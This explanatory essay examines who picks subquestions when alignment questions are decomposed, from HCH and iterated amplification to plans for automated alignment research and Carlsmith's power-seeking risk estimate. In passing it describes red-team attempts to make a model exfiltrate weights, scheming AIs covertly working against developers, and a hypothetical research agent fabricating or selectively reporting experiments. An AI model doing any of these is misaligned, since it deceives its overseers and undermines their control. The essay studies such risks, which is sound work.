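# Who chooses the subquestions when an alignment problem is broken down

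## What it means to break a question into subquestions

An AI company may want to use a newly trained model as a research agent, which writes code, runs experiments and reports the results inside the company, often for hours with little supervision. Someone there must first answer the question "Is the next model safe to use as a research agent?" Nobody can settle this by inspection, so people usually replace it with smaller questions. A simple version has three. Does the model pass behavioural tests, in which evaluators stage situations and watch what it does? Do probes, which read the model's internal activity as it works, show deception? When the company asked attackers to make the model misbehave, did they find failures?

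The question about the research agent is the *root question*, the large question that someone wants answered. The three smaller questions become a *decomposition* once someone adds a rule for turning their answers into an answer to the root question. The person or AI system that writes the decomposition is the *decomposer*, and one that answers a subquestion is an *answerer*. An answerer often never sees the root question. An engineer, for example, can train a probe for deception without knowing that a decision about research agents depends on the result. *Recombination* is the step from the answers back to the root question, and the choice of rule can change the outcome. If one bad answer is enough for a "no", a single successful attack keeps the model out of use, but if a manager reads all three results and forms a view, the same attack may count as a flaw to patch. An *omitted consideration*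 is something that bears on the root question but that no subquestion covers, such as how much damage the company could reverse if the research agent went wrong.

Anthropic did a larger version of this exercise before using its model Claude Mythos Preview for internal work. According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), the company blocked the model from its agentic tools for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. These included an automated behavioural audit, checks for hidden dangerous capabilities, a replay of a week of real coding requests, and attempts by security specialists to get the model to smuggle out model weights or cryptographic keys. (Probes of the model's internals were part of the wider assessment, which ran throughout the later stages of training.) Staff compiled the findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed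 before lifting the block. An *overall safety assessment* is a judgment of this kind, which uses many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely a model is to be safe.

The recommendation was to proceed. Anthropic later found that the testing window had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored use inside the company. It attributed this partly to tests that had not pushed the model hard enough on long-running tasks. The auditing software had trouble simulating very long transcripts, the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and a one-day limit led everyone to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic worried most about long tasks, so this is not a clear case of an omitted consideration. But because the team lacked a test that adequately covered them, the effect on the verdict was much the same as if nobody had raised the concern.

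### Alignment, and why people want AI help with it

The word "alignment" has several uses, including a narrow and influential one from Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on decomposition while at OpenAI. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the operator liked apples. The root question about the research agent is wider than alignment in this sense, because a well-meaning agent can still delete the wrong database, and a probe for deception would not detect a problem with that agent.

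Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives two reasons to involve AI in answering such questions. AI models already help develop their successors, so alignment research that relies on people alone may fall behind. Models may also come to do work that people can no longer check, such as writing millions of lines of code too complicated for any human reader. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of judging AI work that people cannot judge well directly. By August 2026 the first reason had become more pressing. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) starts from the premise that AI is beginning to build itself and that automation would let safety research keep pace. Both publications concern *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments largely by themselves.

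How far such agents can help depends on the kind of task. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, such as raising a score on a fixed test. A *fuzzy task* lacks them, and experts may disagree about the result. Anthropic gives scoping a research project as an example of a fuzzy task, and grants that alignment research often consists of such problems. The question about the research agent is fuzzy because two competent people can read the same evidence and disagree. "Did the model pass this behavioural test?" is much closer to crisp. Much of the appeal of decomposition is that it could turn one question that nobody can grade into several that somebody can, and AI systems can take on those. The two people would still disagree, but about which subquestions to choose and how to combine the answers.

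### Amplification and HCH

Answering hard questions by way of easier ones is an old idea. Its modern form in alignment research goes back to *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016), which sought a procedure for turning a weak question-answering system into a better one. In its toy example, the system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves more readily in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to the system first asks how to quantify solubility, and learns that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system could have answered all three questions from the start, and the person's contribution was to think of them and compare the two amounts.

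The person and the system together make a stronger system, which the person can consult in turn, and the person can repeat this step indefinitely. Christiano argued that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges on something very similar to *HCH* ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised tree in which a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the same person, who can do likewise. Suppose a person called Hugh receives the root question and may consult a machine. The machine answers every subquestion exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so each subquestion in effect goes to another Hugh, who can ask subquestions of his own. Nobody could build the full tree, but it serves as a precise definition of "what Hugh would conclude with practically unlimited help from people who think like Hugh".

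It is unclear whether such a tree can do everything a person can do with enough time. Christiano's own hard case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of a person who has never learned calculus, with each copy working for only a day. Perhaps no copy can understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who must still explain the theory correctly. For the present subject, it matters more that every decomposer in HCH is the same person. More copies add thinking time, and a copy deep in the tree may well notice something that the first Hugh overlooked. But every copy shares any blind spot that affects how Hugh approaches every question, so adding copies will not remove it.

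### Training a model on the whole

HCH is only a definition. Iterated amplification is the training procedure meant to approximate it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure as follows, where H is the human and X is the model being trained.

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
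2. X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another, up to a fixed number of subquestions.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. The developers train X to produce A when it receives Q alone.
5. H starts again with the improved X as assistant.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H is in effect working alone. X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then give slightly better answers by splitting questions into parts that X can now handle. X learns those answers too, and the process continues. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the same loop briefly, with Amp(M) standing for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

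In the case of the research agent, a safety researcher would ask X the three subquestions about tests, probes and attacks, weigh the answers, and write down a verdict. The next version of X would learn to give that verdict directly. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the decomposition is then discarded, and that the trained model may reach its answers by quite different means. They count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it whole. The drawback is that someone who consults the finished model sees a verdict but not the subquestions behind it.

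Ordinary training needs some external measure of a good answer, but this scheme has none. The goal is instead, in the paper's words, "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies of X". An appendix gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The human asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what risks or problems each might have, then splits each of these questions further, into waiting times, construction costs, disruption and so on. The paper notes that if there were an independent measure of a good transit system, nobody would need a human to propose such a split. Without one, the split defines the task, so a consideration missing from the split is also missing from the training target, unless H happens to supply it while combining the answers.

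Christiano and colleagues respond to worries about bad splits by arguing that the subanswers need only help a little. If ten copies of X under human direction do 10% better than one copy alone, X can learn from the result, and the next round starts with a better X. This seems right as an argument about training, but it does not carry over to a single decision about a single model. A company that asks whether its research agent is safe wants to know whether the answer is correct, and an answer that improves on a snap judgment may still be wrong. The three subquestions about the research agent also lack the transit example's open-ended search for "any risks or possible problems", which gives an answerer some room to raise matters the decomposer forgot.

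In the 2018 paper's experiments, a hand-written program did all the splitting. The experiments covered five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network or working out where an element ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times. Splitting the shuffle task takes only arithmetic, since applying a shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. So the loop works when good subquestions are available, but the authors acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

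### From amplification to factored cognition

The general term *factored cognition* comes from a project by the non-profit Ought, described in its *Factored Cognition*. It means solving a hard problem through many small, separate pieces of thinking, each done with limited context. Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment. It first asks what you could find out in 15 minutes at a computer, then what you could find out if you could also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself during that time. Each copy has 15 minutes by its own clock, but its answer reaches you immediately. Ought then gives every copy 100 assistants too, and asks which problems you could now solve and which you still couldn't.

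Ought's motive was close to Christiano's, and it presents the work as bearing on a central part of his approach. Training a machine to deliberate requires records of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to have people think in explicit steps with little context. An answerer who sees only a small piece cannot rely on unrecorded knowledge of the whole, so the record contains most of what went into the answer. Ought later ran experiments with people on tasks including programming puzzles and arguments about film reviews, and by 2022 it had applied the idea to language models. *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) calls a program that describes how to break down a task a "recipe". In Christiano's loop, H both asks the subquestions and combines the answers. A recipe separates the roles more clearly, because a programmer decides in advance how to split the task and language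 models fill in the answers.

### The source of the subquestions

*Debate* is another scalable oversight method, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), arrived at it while trying to understand amplification better.

Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules when they compare the two methods. A Questioner turns a question into subquestions, an Answerer answers them, and a Checker turns the results into a final answer. These are the decomposer, the answerer and the recombination step under other names. Irving and colleagues also say amplification assumes that a person who cannot answer a question can still break it into subquestions whose answers would be enough. This assumption might fail, they say, if a very large number of subquestions could be relevant, because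 picking the ones that would expose a false answer may be too hard for any human.

The early papers say little about where subquestions come from. Christiano and colleagues specify how the model X learns, which questions it trains on, what architecture it has and how much computation it needs. They say only that the human, H, finds a subquestion that would help. A second model learns to imitate H's choices to save human time, and a remark in brackets adds that a very sophisticated X might take over identifying useful subquestions. A defender of HCH could answer that Hugh, the human in that scheme, can ask "How should I split this question?" as his first subquestion, so he need not rely on his own first thoughts. That helps, but Hugh must still judge the list he gets back, and it is hard to notice what is missing from a list on a subject one doesn't know.

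People can break down nearly the same root question in very different ways. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI research agent inside an AI company and the risk that it sabotages research, for example by producing false results. The developers train this agent through debate, and the argument for its safety rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment, and that the setting in which it works can tolerate some errors. These claims barely overlap with the three subquestions about tests, probes and attackers. The training method explains part of the difference, because the first two claims arise only for an agent trained through debate, but the last two would apply to any research agent. A company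 could get a reassuring answer to each of its three subquestions and still not know whether the agent will stay honest after a few months of work, or how many of its errors the research could tolerate.

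## Plans that put only narrow alignment questions to AI

Several researchers have proposed ways to divide alignment research between people and AI systems. They seldom use the word "decomposition", but each proposal requires a decomposer, somebody who decides what the AI should work on. People nearly always start in this role. The proposals differ over which parts of it people should keep, and for how long.

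### Leike's plan

The best-known proposal comes from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu said they believed that a solution to alignment that works at every level of capability is very hard to find. They proposed building an AI system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and letting it help with the rest. They argued that people can evaluate alignment research much more easily than they can produce it, especially with help from AI. In one summarisation task, people found 50% more flaws on average when a model supplied critical comments. Human researchers would therefore gradually spend less time producing research and more time reviewing what AI systems produce.

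People write the questions at the start of this plan, but the AI systems would eventually take over, because they are meant to "conceive, implement, study, and develop" better alignment techniques, and conceiving a technique includes deciding which problem needs one. Leike and his co-authors said that "narrower" AI systems would be enough, by which they meant systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields. They expected these to be easier to align than more general systems. Such a system can still be asked a question as broad as "How should we make the next model safe?" They also admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous if it weren't properly aligned, in which case people would get little help from it.

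In November 2024, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and his later account of the plan depends on that distinction. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) classes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task and reports little progress on such tasks, although his team's work on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. To get around this, he proposes making areas of alignment research measurable, so that agents can work on improving a number. For example, Anthropic measures how well-aligned a production model is by having one model try to elicit misbehaviour from it and another judge the transcript. Where no measure exists yet, Leike suggests that researchers write a rubric, optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard enough to game that the agents produce something interesting.

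When an agent is given a measure to improve, whoever designed the measure has chosen the question. An agent told to lower the rate of misbehaviour in these audits has no reason to examine whether the audits stage the right scenarios. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, though still the best measure of alignment available, so their designers still have much to decide.

He accepts that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, may turn out to be a bottleneck. He has several remedies in mind, such as training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas and filtering the findings afterwards. He also says that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That is a good reason to expect automating the rest to save a lot of time, but it is a poor guide to how much the decisions matter. A safety team might choose its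 three subquestions about the research agent in an afternoon and then spend months on the tests, probes and attacks. If it chose the subquestions badly, those months of work would not make up for it unless somebody went back and changed the list.

### Three places to draw the line

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate some work by checking whether a number went up, and what Carlsmith calls normal science by running experiments or checking the mathematics. In conceptual research they can only think and argue about the result. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science. Carlsmith classes identifying threats, setting overall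 strategy and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as conceptual, and adds that conceptual work helps researchers choose between empirical projects. Whoever breaks an alignment problem into subquestions does much the same work.

Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first, because people have been much better at evaluating that kind of work than at evaluating philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Automated empirical researchers could then test ways of evaluating the rest of the research. For example, they might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, can reproduce those results with the model's help. If a method of oversight works there, people have some reason to trust it on conceptual alignment research too.

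The goal is an "alignment MVP", a term Carlsmith adapts from Leike's "minimum viable product". It means AI labour that can safely do all of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which would include deciding what to study. Carlsmith distinguishes this from hand-off, where people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Short of hand-off, people could let the research run, evaluate it as it appears, and step in only when they see a problem. So people would set the strategy until there is an alignment MVP, and after that they might only supervise. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP requires no major untestable conceptual advance. He grants, though, that the safety case for the MVP is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk.

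Carlsmith counts thinking up new experiments as empirical research, provided that people can test the ideas, so AI agents would be proposing many of the smaller questions quite early. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, written in November for the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He puts the design of benchmarks, metrics and evaluations with conceptual research, although in practice researchers do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. Agents could take over the rest of the experimental work without taking over this design work, and nobody can reliably tell whether a new measure is progress.

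The two writers would differ on the research agent's question about probes. Both would call measuring how often a probe detects deception in a set of transcripts empirical work. Cotton-Barratt would add that deciding what should count as deception in those transcripts, or whether the probe should look for deception at all, is conceptual work. His boundary is more useful here because an agent that chooses the measure is doing part of the decomposer's job, even if someone else chose the topic.

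Cotton-Barratt also expects experimental research to be automated before conceptual research. Experiments on alignment need much the same skills as experiments on making AI more capable, and companies are automating those anyway. For a while there may be plenty of automated experimental work and few good ideas about what it should measure, which makes specifying the right numbers a higher priority. The researcher David Africa reaches a similar view about formal theory. AI can help brainstorm ways to make a concern mathematically precise, but a person must still judge whether a given version captures the right concern, and as carrying out research becomes easier, people with the taste to direct it become more valuable. Neither treats this as permanent. Cotton-Barratt also lists ways to speed up the automation of conceptual research, including curated training data and benchmarks.

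Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) draws the line by trust instead. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and by full deference it means that AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage other risks, and make the strategic decisions. Developers can stop well short of that. They might defer only in certain areas that are hard to check, or go task by task, relying fully on the AI for some tasks and not for others. If AIs were safe to defer to on everything except strategy, people might go on making the strategic choices until later AIs could take those over too. (The essay mostly sets aside the possibility that the AIs are scheming, that is, covertly working against their developers, as a problem to solve separately.)

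People would decide strategy only for a limited time. Redwood Research thinks that AIs no more capable than top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people, so human thinking could soon become uncompetitive. It recommends moving to full deference once the AIs are good enough to make each further round of deference go better. People would still decide long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed. Redwood Research lists "the ability to think of important considerations" among the abilities that AIs may need before full deference. A company that deferred task by task could let its agents run the behavioural tests today while still choosing the tests itself. Under this plan, it would hand over that choice once it trusted the agents to notice what a list of tests leaves out. It would be under pressure to do so earlier, because the much faster agents would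 have to wait for every decision left to a manager.

### Why ask narrow questions at all

The case for this arrangement is strong. Suppose the company asks an AI whether a probe flags 50 transcripts in which the model is known to have lied, without flagging 500 honest ones. An engineer can check the answer by rerunning the probe and counting. If the AI got it wrong, the mistake undermines one line of evidence, and the results of the behavioural tests and the attacks still hold. People also keep control of the work's direction. If the probe does well but the attackers succeed, the safety team can ask a fourth question about the attacks. An AI given the whole root question would have returned only a verdict, which nobody could check the way the engineer checks the probe.

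Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect some parts of a decomposed task to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They still consider decomposition worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they regard how far alignment research meets that condition as an open question.

Compared with the plans above, they put less confidence in people's ability to tell which parts of a task require judgement. Red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, requires judgement even though it seems clear-cut because an attack either works or doesn't. An agent doing it must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. A reader made the same objection in a comment on Leike's post, saying that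 someone who writes research code makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that nobody can double-check them all. When the company asks an AI whether attackers found failures, it also lets the AI decide which failures to look for. In effect, the AI writes its own subquestions, and the safety team sees only the answer to the original question.

This weakens the claim about containing errors more than the claim about checking, because a team can still rerun an attack. But if the same model designed the attacks and the behavioural tests, one flaw in its reasoning could leave the same gap in both. Bowkis and colleagues warn that uncertainties shared between pieces of evidence can make an overall safety assessment overconfident. Using different models or people for each subquestion would help, but would take more resources. A narrow question is still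 better to give an AI than the root question, because answering the root question would involve the same small judgements and many more.

### Who steers as automation proceeds

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketch how the division of labour might change over time. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping people assess whether the next is scheming.

At an early stage, agents try to improve scores on alignment metrics, build environments for evaluations, and monitor other models for misbehaviour. People set the targets and high-level directions, and assemble the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which may be as informal as a survey of research staff. People also make most of the difficult judgements, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether the tests cover enough situations, and whether a model with a better score is better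 aligned or has only learned to satisfy the metric.

At a later stage, agents invent new approaches and metrics, propose research directions within them, and increasingly write the overall safety assessments. Those assessments may come to rely on concepts unfamiliar to people. People evaluate the results, allocate resources and set the broad direction. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to a funding body reviewing the research it has paid for.

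The comparison is apt, and not very reassuring. In the early stage, the safety team would choose tests, probes and attacks for the next research agent. In the later stage, it might receive ten proposals from its agents and fund four. The team would still be in charge and could reject every proposal, but it would influence the questions mostly by choosing among those its agents proposed.

Even at the early stage, having humans choose the research direction may help less than it seems to. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can see whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly what makes that true. Steering is harder because somebody must judge whether each direction is worth pursuing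 and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, which is a judgement about omitted considerations.

Their example of such judgement going wrong is the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves and was widely accepted in nineteenth-century physics. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics could recover from the mistake because further work exposed it, but a company that wrongly concludes that its next model is safe may deploy the model before anyone finds the error. This is a reason to doubt human steering, but not a reason to give the job to AI, because people who cannot tell good steering from bad cannot easily tell whether an AI does it well either.

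*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some direct evidence on how people and models compare at judging research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their initial judgements agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. The team then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for which a strongly confident researcher saw a clear difference in quality. They estimate that experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

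These figures gave a company in mid-2026 reason to leave the choice of research directions to its researchers. But the 77% comes from pairs selected for a clear preference, and the researchers hardly agreed at all in their unfiltered first judgements. The test also treats the researchers' own preferences as the right answers. Nobody carried out the rival proposals to see which was more informative, so a high score shows that a judge shares these researchers' preferences and would not reveal a blind spot they all shared.

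### The client who does not know what to ask

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, makes a more basic objection to the plans. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks anyone who hands alignment research to an AI is in the client's position, because they don't know what they need, which questions to ask, or which requests make sense. Most schemes for automating alignment try to make the AI a better expert but do nothing about the client's ignorance.

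Wentworth's main example involves a person who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. The model doesn't consider the plan, and only predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their manager trusts the answer. The colleague's question was too narrow, because nobody checked whether the model's text had anything to do with the plan's likely results. Wentworth admits that many people would spot this mistake, and expects the real ones to be subtler. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* describes a similar failure with an AI that does exactly what its user wants. The user asks for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, and shares the plans. The design is also easy to turn into a bomb, but the user never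 asked about that, and the AI would have told them if they had.

Wentworth argues that it takes some expertise to recognise an expert, so a developer who doesn't understand alignment cannot reliably train a model to do it well, or even tell which of the model's answers to reward. Worst of all, the developer may not notice the failure. People usually fix a bad process by seeing what went wrong and trying again, but a developer who believes the work succeeded has no reason to do that.

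One reply is that clients learn as they go. A review beneath Wentworth's essay points out that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so clients can benefit from work they could never have done themselves. The reviewer finds it plausible that outsourcing would make progress if a developer moves one step at a time, thinks for a long while about each of the AI's proposals, and guards against deception. The reviewer concedes that a reckless company might consult its AI about alignment and then carry out the reckless plan it suggests. Leike answers instead that the people supervising a human-level automated researcher will be alignment researchers, who can read and understand its work because it is in their own field.

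Wentworth's position overlaps with these replies. He thinks a client with partial understanding does better than one with none, and he advises people who hope to outsource alignment to build up their own expertise, especially on the hardest parts of the problem. The disagreement is over how much of that expertise people can pick up by reviewing an AI's work, and how much they need before they start.

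The question about the research agent gives some support to each side. Suppose the manager who must decide knows little about such agents, asks the three subquestions, gets three good answers and approves the model. The manager does not think to ask how many false results the company could tolerate in its research. In the third week, an engineer discovers that the agent has reported on an experiment it never ran. The manager now knows to ask about false reports when the next model arrives. This is the learning the reply relies on, and it happened because the failure left evidence for the engineer to find. If the agent had run every experiment but chosen, without saying so, the analysis that made each result look best, the reports would have seemed fine, and the manager might have learned nothing for months.

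Anthropic learned about the gaps in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way, once the model was already in use. Lessons learned this way can improve the questions about the next model, but they come late for the model already in use. How much the delay matters depends on whether the company can still undo what the model has done, and none of the manager's three subquestions covered that.

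## How the choice of subquestions changes the final answer

The safety team could have asked how long the agent would work unsupervised, what the agent could damage and who would notice, instead of asking about tests, probes and attacks. Whether a different list of questions would have changed the verdict depends on who answers them. One idealised kind of answerer would reach the same verdict with either list.

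Call A the event that the research agent does serious harm in its first year. A decomposer divides the possibilities into cases B1, B2 and so on up to Bn. The cases are exclusive, so no two can both hold, and exhaustive, so one of them must. Then

P(A) = P(A|B1)P(B1) + P(A|B2)P(B2) + … + P(A|Bn)P(Bn),

where P(A|B1) is the probability of A if B1 holds. Suppose a manager splits the question by whether the agent is deceptive. She gives that a 10% chance, and puts the chance of harm at 40% if it is deceptive and 2% if it isn't, which makes 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%. A colleague suggests splitting instead by whether engineers will review the agent's work every day. She gives that 60%, with a 3% chance of harm if they do and 10% if they don't. The total is 1.8% + 4%, again 5.8%. The two totals must agree if her probabilities are perfectly coherent, meaning that they all obey the laws of probability together.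 A chain of conditions is just as harmless for her, because the probability that X, Y and Z all happen is always P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|X and Y).

Nobody has coherent probabilities ready for every question. People work out an answer when someone asks, and the way the question is put affects what they think about. This is also why decomposition is worth doing. A perfectly coherent manager could have said 5.8% at the start, and the split would have taught her nothing. With real answerers, a decomposer can affect the result by arranging the subquestions as a chain of conditions or as a list of routes to failure, by wording them one way or another, by splitting more or less finely, and by fixing the rule for recombination. (A list that isn't exhaustive has omitted considerations as well, and those would mislead even a coherent answerer.)

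### Carlsmith's six premises

A long dispute about the first of these choices concerns a much larger root question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He split the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The premises concern APS systems, his term for AI systems that have *advanced* capabilities, make and carry out *plans*, and are *strategically* aware, meaning that they understand what they could do with power over people.

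| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
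| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and told readers to hold the numbers very lightly. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. He did not change the premises to get there, and a chain of this length needs only modest changes in the answers to double. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would give 10.4%. (These are illustrative figures, not Carlsmith's.)

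### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objected to this way of splitting a question before the report was written, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was Nate Silver, a statistician who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74%. Silver's estimate of 50% per stage would have made that chance 25%.

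Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind. First, people estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. If Trump had won the first four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and the last two should have looked easier. Second, people forget that there may be other ways to reach the final outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. To match the markets, Silver would have needed figures like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which sound too high to anyone who has been warned about overconfidence.

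In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least Carlsmith's 5% but thought that figure much too low. Much of the disagreement was about AI itself. For example, Soares did not expect society to respond well to early disasters. But he also objected to the form of the argument. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that the method had produced most of it.

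The opposite bias appears when the decomposer lists routes to failure. Suppose an answerer knows nothing about the research agent and says 50% to everything. One decomposer asks whether the agent will want to sabotage the work, whether it will get the chance, whether the monitors will miss it, and whether the damage will last. All four must happen, so multiplying the answers gives about a 6% chance of lasting damage. Another decomposer asks about four separate routes to lasting damage: sabotage, honest error, hijacking by outsiders, and misuse by an employee. If any one of them is enough and they are independent, the same answers give about 94%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of subquestions, since the answerer said 50% to all of them.

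Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. His report warns that the result may depend too much on the number of premises, and an appendix repeats the argument with three. He gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If middling probabilities had driven the original figure, the shorter argument should have given a noticeably higher one. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. He also reversed the argument, listing reasons to expect that things will be fine, and got a probability of about 95% that they will be. Soares replied that this version lists routes to survival, since the failure of any one premise is enough to avoid catastrophe. It would therefore push an uncertain reader towards a survival chance of 7 in 8 with three premises,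 or 63 in 64 with six.

Soares thought Carlsmith should compare a chain of conditions for catastrophe with a chain of conditions for survival. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival, though Soares says these are not his own numbers. Carlsmith answered that this result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three conditions, and that it surely doesn't in every case.

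That reply is correct, but it applies to Carlsmith's own chain too. As he acknowledges, catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. For instance, a lab might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. So the product is a lower bound on the risk of this kind of catastrophe, and he would add a percentage point or two to it. Soares's example also gives a lower bound, since survival is at most 22.5% likely if all three conditions are necessary. "At least 5%" and "at least 77.5%" are compatible unless a reader takes 5% to be close to the actual risk. Whether it is close depends on how much of the risk the six premises leave out. Carlsmith thinks they cover most of it, because almost any story of this kind includes enormous damage and a complete loss of human power. The exceptions that worry him most are catastrophes without strong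 incentives, and ones where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. He doubts that these make up more than half of the risk.

### Why state the premises at all

Yudkowsky recommends against multiplying probabilities in this way, but several commenters on his post disagreed. One asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or making the three mistakes while doing so. Another relayed a remark by a forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

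Carlsmith's defence is that some claims do require many things to happen. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimates the probability of this in one step will probably put it too high, and Carlsmith points out that using very few premises can hide how many conditions must be met. He thinks it takes judgement to find the breakdown that shows as many separate conditions as an argument has, and no more. If one underlying fact would make several premises true together, it should be a premise itself. In Silver's case this might have been "Trump is an unusually effective campaigner".

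The defence is convincing, and it gives the decomposer an even larger role, because someone must already know a subject well to tell which conditions belong together. Carlsmith and Soares both know this subject well and still disagree about the right breakdown.

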